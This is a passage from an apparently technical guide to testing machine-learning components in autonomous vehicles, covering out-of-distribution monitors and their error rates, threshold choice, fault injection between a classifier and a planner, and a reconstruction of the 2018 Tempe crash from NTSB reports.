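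A monitor can also use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Developers train the autoencoder only on familiar images, so it should reconstruct those well and an unfamiliar one, such as an image of a dust storm, badly. The monitor uses the reconstruction error as its score. DataEval's *Identify out-of-distribution samples*, a guide written partly for test engineers, demonstrates this method and another that measures an image's distance to the nearest training images.

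Some monitors only apply rules to the system's state. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. It rejects a picture if the aircraft's position or attitude is outside fixed ranges, such as a roll of more than 10 degrees to either side. Engineers can verify and even certify such rules. But rules can only check what has been measured, and this monitor couldn't check the weather because the dataset didn't record it.

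### The guidebook's four questions

The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems proposes four questions for the component that decides, during operation, whether to rely on a model:

| Question | Example from the fleet | How a monitor could check |
|---|---|---|
| **Is the system in a state that was rare or unknown during learning?** | The vehicle is tilted on a steep slope at night | Rules on tilt, light and visibility |
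| **Is the input outside the range of the training, tuning and test data?** | The picture is browner and flatter than any in the data | Distance or reconstruction error |
| **Is the output outside the range seen during learning?** | All four raw scores are lower than for any training image | Limits on the raw scores |
| **Would a very small change in the input alter the output?** | "Rock" becomes "bush" when the picture gets 1% brighter | Running the classifier again on slightly altered copies |

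A monitor can answer each question correctly and still miss a problem. Suppose it checks brightness and colour separately, and the training data include clear nights and brown, sandy days. A picture of a dusty night then passes because it is no darker than the clear nights and no browner than the sandy days. The fourth question can catch an unstable label, but it misses errors that stay the same. If the classifier calls the dust-coated boulder a bush at every brightness, the answer to that question reveals no problem, and the vehicle hits the boulder.

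### Measuring the monitor

The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of familiar inputs that it flags. Both rise when the team makes the monitor more sensitive, so a detection rate means little unless the false alarm rate is reported with it.

Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance across all thresholds with one number, AUROC, called AUC in the earlier discussion of malicious prompts. It is the chance that a randomly picked unfamiliar input gets a higher score than a randomly picked familiar one.

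Two monitors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of unfamiliar inputs at the same false alarm rate. Suppose monitor A scores 90% of unfamiliar inputs higher than any familiar one and scores the rest as if they were familiar. Monitor B scores every unfamiliar input above 95% of the familiar ones but below the top 5%. Both have an AUROC of 0.95. If the system can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of familiar inputs, A catches about 90% of the unfamiliar inputs and B catches none.

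The false alarm rate is easier to measure than the detection rate, because familiar images are plentiful. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases*, a 2022 paper on safety arguments, points out that nobody has a representative collection of everything a system wasn't built for. It concludes that testers can compare advanced detectors with one another on given datasets but can't state an absolute detection rate. It makes an exception for simple checks on known causes. If half of all out-of-scope use happens because a vehicle has left Germany, and a location check notices this 99% of the time, a safety argument can claim a detection rate of 49.5% while assuming that no other check detects anything.

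A week's driving yields little data, even for a condition the team can sample. If the monitor flags 18 of 20 unseen conditions, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The range is wider if several of the 20 came from one storm.

### Sixty-seven alarms a week

Suppose the fleet's monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. Of the 1,000 obstacles the fleet meets each week, 20 are in unseen conditions, and the monitor flags 18 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49. That makes 67 alarms, of which 18, or 27%, are real.

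The low share comes from the rarity of unseen conditions, and the same monitor looks quite different elsewhere:

| Unseen conditions per 1,000 obstacles | Alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 52 | 3% |
| **20** | 67 | 27% |
| **200** | 220 | 82% |
| **500** | 475 | 95% |

The last row resembles a laboratory test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images. A supplier could truthfully report that 95% of alarms in such a test were real, but the buyer would find that nearly three in four alarms in use were false.

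An operator who receives these alarms may start to dismiss them. On average, 27% of the alarms are real, but the share varies with conditions. In a week without dust or anything else unusual, about 50 alarms come in and all are false. When a storm reaches the fleet, most alarms are real, but by then the operators have had weeks of practice at ignoring them. The guidebook asks testers to check a human backup for problems of attention, fatigue, response time and bias, and a trial made up only of storms would miss this habit of ignoring alarms. The absence of an alarm is still informative, because only 2 of the 933 obstacles without one (0.2%) are in unseen conditions, compared with 2% of all obstacles.

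These figures count one decision per obstacle, but the classifier sends ten messages a second. A vehicle that first detects an obstacle at 40 metres and approaches at 10 metres per second receives about 40 messages before reaching it. If the monitor had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each message, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Neighbouring frames look alike, so the real figure would be lower. A requirement still has to specify whether the 5% is per frame, per obstacle or per hour.

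The number of inputs also affects missed detections. In *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vasiliuk (2025) shows that performance depends on the rate of outliers and the number of samples processed, and argues for looking at the worst expected event within a limited number of samples instead of the average. Two misses a week add up to about 100 a year, and a single miss may be enough to end users' trust in the fleet.

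### Choosing the threshold

The team can trade missed detections for false alarms by moving the threshold. The fleet's monitor might have these three settings:

| Threshold | Unseen conditions caught | False alarms | Total alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | 12 of 20 | 10 | 22 | 55% |
| **Middle** | 18 of 20 | 49 | 67 | 27% |
| **Low** | 19 of 20 | 147 | 166 | 11% |

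Changing the monitor's setting from high to middle catches six more unseen conditions a week and adds 39 false alarms. Changing it from middle to low catches one more condition and adds 98 false alarms.

Whether that last step is worthwhile depends on what an alarm triggers. If the vehicle only slows down, it loses about four seconds over the last 40 metres, so even 147 false alarms delay the whole fleet by a total of ten minutes a week. If each alarm takes an operator five minutes, the low setting takes up 14 hours of operator time. A team could use two thresholds, a low one for slowing down and a high one for calling a person. A curve of the two rates often has a bend, and the guidebook warns that this apparent compromise may not be the best setting for the mission.

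### Inputs close to the training data and far from it

The 90% detection rate in the example is generous. Li, Lu and colleagues tested output-based monitors on 14 networks trained on ImageNet. With thresholds that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar pictures, the monitors missed over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. At that rate, the fleet's monitor would catch fewer than 8 of its 20 unseen conditions a week, and only about one alarm in seven would be real. For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the monitors missed over 95% of the examples from one unfamiliar collection and over 92% from another, compared with the 95% that would be missed by flagging 5% of inputs at random.

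Unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data are especially hard to detect. In one experiment, Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the network had learned features that separate cats from trucks, and dogs share most of those features.

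They also estimated the best result any distance monitor could achieve by training a simple classifier on the internal features with the correct answers supplied. Even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data, this ideal monitor's AUROC was more than 0.05 below perfect on unfamiliar pictures close to ImageNet. Real monitors did worse, largely because most features are irrelevant to the task. Keeping only the useful features raised the AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average, but which features are useful varies from case to case. Features chosen to detect one unfamiliar collection made the monitor worse at detecting others, so a team that tunes its monitor to detect dust may make it worse at detecting goats.

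Adding an "anything else" category to the classifier has a similar limit. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra category but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

Inputs far from the training data should be easier to detect, and they often are. Dario and colleagues damaged 2,212 runway pictures in five ways at three strengths. They tested an appearance monitor, which flags a picture if its brightness, saturation, complexity or amount of edges is extreme by the standards of the training set, and a feature monitor, which draws boxes around the internal features of correct detections. Their figures work out as follows:

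| Damage | Errors stopped by appearance monitor | Correct results it rejected | Errors stopped by feature monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Light fog** | 37% | 41% | 21% |
| **Heavy fog** | 96% | 94% | 27% |
| **Light defocus** | 30% | 35% | 22% |
| **Heavy defocus** | 100% | 100% | 21% |
| **Heavy noise** | 100% | 100% | 6% |

The appearance monitor caught a third of the errors under light damage and nearly all of them under heavy damage. But how different an input looks to a person doesn't reliably predict whether a monitor will flag it. Pictures of striped textures look nothing like ImageNet's photographs of objects, yet output-based monitors did about as well as chance on them in Li, Lu and colleagues' tests. Detection depends on how different the input is in the features the network has learned. Claros Olivares (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation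 and Training Paradigm Shifts*, likewise found that the learned features largely determine how well detection works. A detection rate measured with one classifier may therefore not hold for the next version, so the team has to test the monitor again after every retraining.

### Unfamiliar or wrong

In light fog, the appearance monitor rejected a larger share of the correct results than of the wrong ones. It detected fog, as designed, but the presence of fog was a poor predictor of where the model would fail. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, had argued that unfamiliarity is the wrong target because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input, in which case the monitor rejects a correct result, or wrong about a familiar one, in which case it raises no alarm. They proposed judging monitors by whether they reject wrong predictions,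 a task they called out-of-model-scope detection.

They also objected that nobody can say exactly where unfamiliarity begins. When they brightened a set of photographs in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, but no single step obviously made the pictures unfamiliar. It is much clearer whether the network's answer is correct, at least while a person can still recognise the object.

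To test the argument, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect unfamiliarity detector by using the true labels that marked each image as familiar or unfamiliar. They applied it to two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the networks' errors in most cases. It missed more when the images were distorted or altered by an attacker.

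The share of mistakes that the detector misses could be far higher in ordinary use. Their tests included many new objects, which the network necessarily got wrong and the detector could easily catch. The fleet meets few unseen conditions, so most of its classifier's mistakes would involve familiar ones. If the classifier is wrong about 10% of familiar obstacles and 25% of unseen ones, as it was for results at 0.9 confidence, it makes 98 mistakes a week in familiar conditions and 5 in unseen ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would stop only 5 of those 103 mistakes.

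Later work has largely accepted the new criterion. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, counts a monitor as good if it rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is familiar. Li, Lu and colleagues go further in one respect, arguing that the usual methods don't measure unfamiliarity, because output-based monitors measure whether the model's output is split between types and distance monitors measure whether its features are unusual. They add that many users would rather have a model that copes with a noisy picture than one that flags it. Training a network to give less confident outputs on unfamiliar examples improved detection on most of their tests of new objects but lowered accuracy by over 10% on pictures whose style or quality had changed.

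Dario and colleagues, including Guérin, give the best reply in favour of flagging unfamiliar inputs. Their feature monitor, which is meant to catch errors, did badly on damaged pictures. Under heavy noise, it stopped 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct results. This is probably because it examines the features of each runway the model detects, so it has nothing to examine when noise makes the model miss the runway. The team recommends checking the operating conditions first, then the picture's appearance, then the model's internal features. So errors are the right thing to count, but a monitor that looks only for signs of error inside the model can fail when the model does.

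Buyers should also check what a supplier means by "model scope". For Guérin and colleagues, an input is in scope if the model gets it right. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) instead calls it in scope if the model's internal representation contains the meaningful features on which its prediction relies. The paper presents this as a way to monitor the "situation representation", which guidance from Europe's aviation regulator lists alongside the input and the output. Such a monitor could catch a confident answer that isn't based on meaningful features, but a model can have the right features and still be wrong.

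### Errors stopped and work lost

Dario and colleagues score every monitor with three numbers, each a share of all inputs. Safety gain is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor rejected. Residual hazard is the share that the model got wrong and the monitor let through. Availability cost is the share that the model got right and the monitor rejected. The fleet's perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs has a safety gain of 0.005, a residual hazard of 0.098 and an availability cost of 0.015.

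On undamaged runway pictures, the model made an error in 20.2% of cases. The three monitors together had a safety gain of 0.097 and an availability cost of 0.311, so they stopped about half the errors. That sounds respectable until one compares it with rejecting pictures at random:

| Monitor | Pictures rejected | Errors stopped | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
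| **Operating conditions** | 20.5% | 23% | 19.6% |
| **Appearance** | 19.1% | 20% | 19.9% |
| **Internal features** | 10.6% | 20% | 18.1% |
| **All three** | 40.8% | 48% | 17.7% |

The monitors rejected 40.8% of the pictures and stopped 48% of the errors. Rejecting the same number of pictures at random would have stopped about 40.8% of the errors, so the pictures the monitors accepted were only slightly safer than the full set. Most of the improvement over random rejection came from the feature monitor. Dario and colleagues judge the availability too low for safety-critical use, but their monitors were deliberately simple, so better ones may perform better. Any supplier's figures should include the comparison with random rejection, which requires no extra testing.

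SEI doubts that any method will detect every unreliable prediction. It treats detection as a last line of defence, behind thorough testing, monitors for known failures, and analysis of the conditions in which the model works.

Counting the classifier's errors can also be misleading, because not every error harms the mission. Wang and colleagues studied four complete systems and found that signs of unfamiliarity in some modules had little connection with errors in the final output. Even so, using simple combinations of unfamiliarity and uncertainty scores to reject doubtful cases improved performance on corrupted data by up to 38%.

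For the fleet, the most serious errors are other obstacles mislabelled as bushes. If the monitor flags 90% of the 60 "bush" results in dust, regardless of which are right, it prevents about 26 of the 29 collisions and causes 28 needless detours. By that count, a monitor that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones is well worth having, although a perfect version of it would stop only 5 of the classifier's 103 weekly mistakes.

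The figure of 26 depends on the monitor flagging wrong results as often as right ones, which it may not do. If the classifier confidently labels a boulder as a bush, the boulder's internal features may be close to those of real bushes, and a distance monitor would then let through the results that lead to a collision. The team should therefore measure the detection rate on the 29 wrong results separately.

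## Feeding uncertain results to downstream components

Even if the monitor flagged all 29 wrong "bush" results, the flags would prevent collisions only if they reached the planner in time and the planner steered round the flagged objects. Testers can check this without images of dust by using fault injection, which means sending the planner messages they have chosen. The difficult part is choosing messages that resemble the classifier's real mistakes.

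### From recordings to an error model

The team first records every message the classifier sends, both on ordinary drives and in tests of unseen conditions. It stores the obstacle's true type and position, the visibility and the light with each message. It then uses these recordings to build an error model, a program that takes the true scene and produces messages the classifier might have sent. For a boulder 30 metres away in dust, the model might produce "rock, 0.85" in most runs, "rock 0.48, bush 0.45" in some and "bush, 0.96" in a few.

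Playing the recordings back is simpler, but they no longer match the vehicle's situation once it behaves differently from the vehicle that made them. If the original vehicle approached a boulder at 10 metres per second and the vehicle under test slows to 5, the boulder in the recorded messages gets closer twice as fast as the one in the test. An error model avoids this by calculating each message from the vehicle's current position. A test is closed-loop if the vehicle's actions change what it receives next, and open-loop if the inputs are fixed in advance. Open-loop playback is good enough for checking how the planner interprets a message, but a test of whether the vehicle hits anything has to be closed-loop.

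### Why independent errors are too kind

Suppose the classifier mistakes boulders for bushes in 10% of its messages. The easiest error model gives every message an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The fleet's planner handles these errors well because it acts on the most cautious label when the label changes at least twice in a second, so a stray "bush" among "rock" messages does no harm. It takes about ten wrong messages in a row to make the planner treat a boulder as a bush.

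If e is the share of messages that are wrong, and s is the chance that another wrong message follows a wrong one, then the chance that k consecutive messages are all wrong is

P = e × sᵏ⁻¹

If a classifier is wrong in 10% of its messages and its errors are independent, the chance that ten consecutive messages are all wrong is one in ten billion. But the causes of real errors tend to persist. For example, the camera may view the same boulder through the same dust, from nearly the same angle, for several seconds. If each wrong message has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the chance of ten in a row rises to about one in 26. At ten messages per second, a run of wrong messages then lasts one second on average. The classifier's accuracy is 90% in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether its errors are independent.

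Errors also cluster by condition. An error model fitted to the fleet's whole week, which had 103 mistakes in 1,000 obstacles, would inject errors at a rate of 10.3% in every condition. It would almost never produce a storm in which a quarter of the labels are wrong for every vehicle at once. The team should therefore estimate e and s separately for each condition and obstacle type. It may have too few recordings of dust at night to estimate s. It can then run the test with several values of s and report the value at which collisions begin.

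### Injecting the messages

In the first run, the injection tool should pass every message from the classifier to the planner unchanged. If the vehicle behaves differently than it does without the tool, the tool is adding a delay or altering the messages, and the team has to fix that before injecting anything.

The team then injects one form of uncertain result at a time, following the rows of the response table. It varies how long each fault lasts, using values on both sides of every limit. The planner must stop the vehicle when no message arrives for 0.3 seconds, so the team tries gaps of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 seconds. It should also try repeated short gaps. If the network loses every second message, no gap exceeds 0.2 seconds, so the planner could run on half its messages indefinitely without breaking a rule.

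When the uncertainty starts matters as much as how long it lasts. Suppose the classifier reports "bush, 0.90" until the obstacle is 18 metres away, then splits its confidence between rock and bush. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle travels 2 metres before the brakes respond and another 12.5 metres while stopping. It stops 3.5 metres from the obstacle instead of the required 5, even though the planner met its time limit. If the same split had begun at 30 metres, the vehicle would have stopped well outside the required distance. A team that always injects the fault when the obstacle first comes into view won't find this problem.

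Tests of combinations come last because their failures are harder to trace. The seven forms in the response table make 21 pairs, or 42 if order matters, as it often does. A message based on an image 0.4 seconds old isn't late under the fleet's rules, but it can arrive after a newer message. If the older message labels an object "bush" and the newer one labels it "rock", a planner that uses messages in order of arrival will switch back to "bush".

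In every run, the team measures how soon the vehicle braked, how far from the obstacle it stopped, and how fast it was going if it hit something. The team also counts needless stops and late deliveries. It compares each run with an otherwise identical one without the fault, because the vehicle might have stopped anyway.

Most of these runs will take place in simulation, but some should use the real computers and networks to include real delays. On a track, the vehicle needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on the interface under test. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems notes that such a safeguard lets testers run more aggressive tests.

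Changing the messages may not be enough if the downstream component has another source of information. In one of the tracking systems that Wang and colleagues studied, the tracker received both the detector's boxes and the image. Altering only the boxes would make them contradict the image in a way that might never happen in use.

### Faults to look for

Most faults at the interface leave a trace, but usually only in a comparison of what one component sent with what the next one used:

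| Fault | Example from the fleet | Trace in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidence dropped** | "Rock, 0.48" reaches the planner as "rock" | The planner acts the same way at 0.48 as at 0.97 |
| **Forced best guess** | "Cannot classify" becomes "bush" because the planner's software accepts only four types | The classifier's log contains refusals and the planner's contains none |
| **"Unknown" read as "nothing there"** | A program discards obstacles without a type, and the planner finds a clear road | The classifier reports a position, but the planner's list of obstacles is empty |
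| **History lost when a label changes** | "Vehicle" becomes "bush", and the planner treats it as a new, stationary object | The obstacle gets a new number, and its recorded speed returns to zero |
| **Stale value reused** | The camera freezes, and a program keeps resending the last message | The sending time advances while the image time and confidences stay the same |
| **Uncertainty counted twice** | The classifier lowers its confidence for dust, and the planner lowers it again | The planner's confidence is below the classifier's by a fixed ratio |

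A stale value can get past the rules meant to catch it. If a program keeps resending an old value, the rule on missing messages doesn't apply because messages are still arriving. If the program also stamps each copy with a new image time, the rule on late messages doesn't apply either. The planner then follows its table correctly, but the vehicle is acting on results from an old image.

Counting the same uncertainty twice usually makes a vehicle too cautious. If the classifier has already lowered its confidence to 0.85 because of dust, and the planner reduces it by another 10%, the result is about 0.77 and the vehicle slows down unnecessarily. Counting the same evidence twice is more dangerous because it makes the planner overconfident. If ten consecutive messages each report "rock 0.6, bush 0.4", a planner that treats them as independent observations raises the odds of 1.5 to 1 to the tenth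 power and reaches a confidence of 0.98. But all ten images show the same object through the same dust, so the later ones add very little information. This error appears in the logs as planner confidence that climbs steadily while the classifier's stays the same.

### The Tempe crash

Lost history and the treatment of unknown objects both contributed to a crash in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system. At 9:58 p.m. it was travelling at about 45 mph (20 metres per second), with an operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman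 was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, the goal was to travel along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal. The system treated them as static, and as obstacles only if they were directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's label changed, the system stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

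| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| **5.6** | Vehicle | None |
| **5.2** | Other | Static |
| **4.2** | Vehicle | Static |
| **3.9** | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car's |
| **3.8 to 2.7** | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Static after each change, otherwise along the next lane |
| **2.6** | Bicycle | Static |
| **2.5** | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
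| **1.5** | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| **1.2** | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The sensors tracked the woman from 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was 107 metres away, until the crash. The system never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross.

At 1.5 seconds the system planned to steer round her, but by 1.2 seconds it no longer could. It then began a one-second period without emergency braking, which Uber called action suppression. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, either the system was supposed to verify the hazard or the operator was to take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began.

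When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, even the strongest braking the system allowed could not prevent a collision. In that situation, the system was designed only to sound an alert and slow the car gradually. The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight of operators among the contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The software fault was one of several causes, but the one that fault injection could have exposed.

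The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how late the system was. It limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and jerk (the rate at which deceleration builds up) to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, a full stop from 20 metres per second takes about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. By then it had been tracking her for more than three seconds, but it did not recognize the emergency until about a second later.

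Even without the one-second delay, if the car had started emergency braking 1.2 seconds before the crash, the jerk limit would have kept the impact speed at roughly 30 to 35 mph. With the limit of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph. A test that checked only whether the delay was gone would have missed most of this difference in impact speed.

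### A test that would have exposed the fault

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. The company also trained its operators with motorised dummies that crossed the road. The software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk if it kept labelling the person "pedestrian", so a test with a clearly visible dummy might have gone well. The fault appeared when the label was wrong or unstable, and a tester can create that condition by injecting such labels.

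In simulation, an object crosses the road at walking pace on a collision course with a car travelling at 45 mph. The planner receives the object's correct position in every run, and the tester changes only the label:

| Label | What late braking would indicate |
|---|---|
| **"Pedestrian" throughout** | The planner can't handle a crossing even with the right label |
| **"Bicycle" throughout** | The assumed goal outweighs the observed movement |
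| **"Other" throughout** | The planner treats unknown objects as static |
| **"Vehicle" and "other" in turn** | The planner loses the history at each change |
| **The sequence from the crash** | These faults in combination |

The object follows the same path in every run, so the car should brake at nearly the same time. The team might require that braking start no more than 0.2 seconds later than in the first run and that the car stop before reaching the object. Judging by the NTSB's description, the 2018 software would probably have passed the first run and failed the last three. The run that uses "bicycle" throughout is harder to predict, because the system would have kept the object's history, and a few seconds of sideways movement might have outweighed the assumed goal.

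The braking delay needs a separate test. The tester places an object in the car's path 1.2 seconds ahead, gives it a steady, correct label, and measures the time until full braking and the speed at impact. Uber had designed the delay, but this test would have shown how large its effect would be in a real emergency.

The supply team can adapt the label test to its own rules. A dummy crosses the track while the injected label switches between "vehicle" and "bush" every 1.2 seconds, with "person" kept below 0.10. The label never changes twice within a second, so the row on changing labels doesn't apply. Whether the vehicle stops then depends on whether the planner stores the object's past positions.

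After the crash, Uber made the system keep an object's history when its label changes, and added crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new software labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it, early enough to have prevented the crash.

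This is good evidence about that situation, but weak evidence about the new path prediction. The new software identified the pedestrian early, so the run may barely have tested what happens when the label keeps changing. The software also included other changes, so nobody can credit the result to any one of them. A tester could learn more by injecting the old sequence of labels into the new software.

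### Component scores and system failures

Because errors cluster, a classifier with a lower error rate can be more dangerous than one with a higher rate. Suppose the team tests two classifiers on 1,000 approaches to a boulder, with 40 messages in each. The first is wrong in 5% of its messages, scattered at random, and the planner corrects for nearly all of them. The second is wrong in only 3%, but its errors are all 40 messages in each of 30 approaches, so the vehicle hits 30 boulders. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) therefore advise assessors to check that a model performs as well in the full system as it does in isolation.

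Wang and colleagues made one of the broader comparisons of individual modules with whole systems, covering driving, tracking, speech and dialogue. The driving system averaged the steering angles from three neural networks. The tracking system had a detector followed by a tracker, and the speech system had one module to process the sound and another to produce the text. The dialogue system passed each request through four modules in turn. The researchers corrupted the inputs in five ways at three strengths, using changes such as blur for images, echo for sound and misspellings for text.

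The driving system shows how combining components can make a result worse. The figures are the typical error in the predicted steering angle, so lower is better:

| Images | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Undamaged** | 0.065 | 0.054 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| **Heavy motion blur** | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.183 | 0.143 |

On undamaged images, the averaged prediction was more accurate than any single network's. Under heavy blur it was less accurate than the first network's alone, because the system gave the two failing networks the same weight as before. The first network had the worst score on undamaged images, so a developer who selected components by that score would have removed the one that performed best under heavy blur. The tests were open-loop, meaning the system predicted steering angles for recorded images and never steered a car. In a moving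 car, each steering error would change the next image, and the errors could accumulate or cancel out.

Small errors in the input can also ruin the output of a long chain of modules. The best version of the dialogue system completed 70.5% of its tasks with clean text. When the researchers swapped two letters in about 15% of the words, it completed 47.5%. When they did this to 75% of the words, it completed 3.2%.

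The tracking system's uncertainty score could improve when the tracker failed. Wang and colleagues estimated uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, using ten runs per input. When the images were heavily damaged, the tracker often returned "nothing tracked". Runs that all return nothing agree perfectly, so the measured uncertainty could fall as the images got worse. A second measure, which compared each run with the tracker's normal output, did better. A supply team that monitors disagreement should therefore record empty results separately.

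For the speech system, they also checked whether each module's uncertainty rose along with errors in the final text. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two quantities rank all cases in the same order and about 0 if unrelated. They tested four versions of the system under 15 kinds and strengths of damage. The second module's uncertainty followed the errors more closely than the first module's in all 60 comparisons, with τ values from 0.01 to 0.81. In two of the four versions, the first module's uncertainty had little or no relation to the errors in most cases.

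The first module was often the better place to detect damaged sound, probably because it receives the sound directly, while the second module outputs the text that is judged right or wrong. The best place to detect an unfamiliar input may therefore be a poor place to predict a failure. Wang and colleagues reported this comparison only for speech, and the result may not hold for a vehicle. The supply team can check this by recording the uncertainty at every stage and calculating how well each stage's uncertainty predicts collisions.

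The improvement of up to 38% from rejecting doubtful cases also came from the speech system. The best method rejected only the 1% of results that ranked highest for both uncertainty and unfamiliarity. However, the 38% was for only one of the system's four versions, with slightly slowed speech. In the other three, the improvement was never more than about 12%. With speech at double speed, the improvement was about 1% or less in all four versions.

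Rejecting 1% of the transcripts cut the error rate by 38%, from 0.214 wrong words per spoken word to about 0.133. If the recordings were of similar length, the rejected transcripts must have had about eight wrong words for every word spoken. Extra words count as errors, so this suggests that a few transcripts contained far more words than were spoken. Rejecting them is useful, but a buyer shouldn't expect the same gain in a system whose errors are spread more evenly.

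A good component contributes nothing if the integrators switch it off. The Volvo in Tempe had its own emergency braking, which was inactive during automated driving. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Testing that component alone would have given an excellent result that didn't apply to the car as Uber operated it.

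### Failure path testing

A failure path is a sequence of events that could lead to an error or an unwanted result. For the supply vehicles, one might begin with dust on the lens. The classifier reports "cannot classify", a program discards the obstacle because it has no type, the planner treats the road as clear, and the vehicle keeps its speed. The team can inject a fault at any step. If the team deletes the obstacle from the planner's list and nothing later in the path stops the vehicle, a mistake in that one program is enough to cause a collision.

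The Department of Defense's guidebook extends this kind of testing to faults unrelated to AI, including slow networks, exhausted memory and two processes using the same data at once. These faults can also produce uncertain results. For example, a classifier short of processing time may send its messages late, perhaps when a crowded scene requires the most processing. For each fault, testers check that the system reports the problem, records it, and recovers or reduces its functions in a controlled way. Tests of the fallback cover how well the vehicle performs after that.

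The guidebook recommends automating these tests and repeating them after every code change. The supply team should also repeat them after retraining the classifier, with an error model built from the new classifier's mistakes. A planner tuned to the old classifier's mistakes may handle different ones badly.

No team can map every failure path in a complex system, and according to the guidebook, some failures don't appear immediately. For example, if the planner stores a little data for each refusal and never deletes it, the vehicle may handle the first 1,000 refusals correctly and run out of memory later. Some runs should therefore continue for hours after the injected fault ends.

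### Tracing the cause

When a test ends in a collision, the team has to find the component responsible, and error messages may not help. The driving system in Tempe reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, because each part was working as designed.

The guidebook recommends building instruments into the system that record sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and the steps of each decision. Its name for this is "cognitive instrumentation". For the supply vehicles, the records should include:

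- every message as the classifier sent it and as the planner received it
- the time of the original image, on a clock that all components share
- a number for each obstacle that stays the same when the label changes
- the rule the planner applied and the action it ordered
- what the brakes and steering then did
- the software versions and confidence limits in force

The last item is easy to forget. Smith and colleagues point out that someone can undermine a model without touching it by changing a threshold in a settings file. A careless edit to that threshold would have the same effect.

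With these records, the team can compare a failed run with one that is identical except for the injected fault, and look for the first unintended difference. Later differences are less useful because once the vehicle moves differently, its sensor readings change too. The team can then test its explanation by repeating the failed run with one value corrected. If the vehicle brakes in time once the planner gets the obstacle's full history, the loss of history caused the failure. If it still brakes late, the team corrects the next value along the data path.

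At ten messages a second, one vehicle produces 288,000 messages in an eight-hour shift, not counting images. Recording them all can slow the computers and change the delays under test, so the team should repeat its time-critical runs with less recording. According to the guidebook, the records may not explain why a neural network gave a particular answer. But they can show that "bush, 0.96" came from the classifier and that the planner followed its rules, which is enough to determine which component needs work.

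The records also have to show what the machinery did. In Tempe, investigators could follow the labels and predicted paths to a tenth of a second, and they knew that the system had planned to slow the car in the last fifth of a second. But because of a slight communication delay, they couldn't establish whether it had begun to do so before the operator took the wheel.

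## Testing the fallback and the handover to people

A fallback is whatever a system uses when it stops relying on its AI subsystem. In Tempe, the test car's fallback was its operator, who was distracted, and it failed along with the software. Other systems switch to a simpler controller or stop. A fallback seldom runs, so its faults can stay hidden for months, and when it does run, conditions are already bad. The team therefore has to force it to run in tests.

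### Runtime assurance

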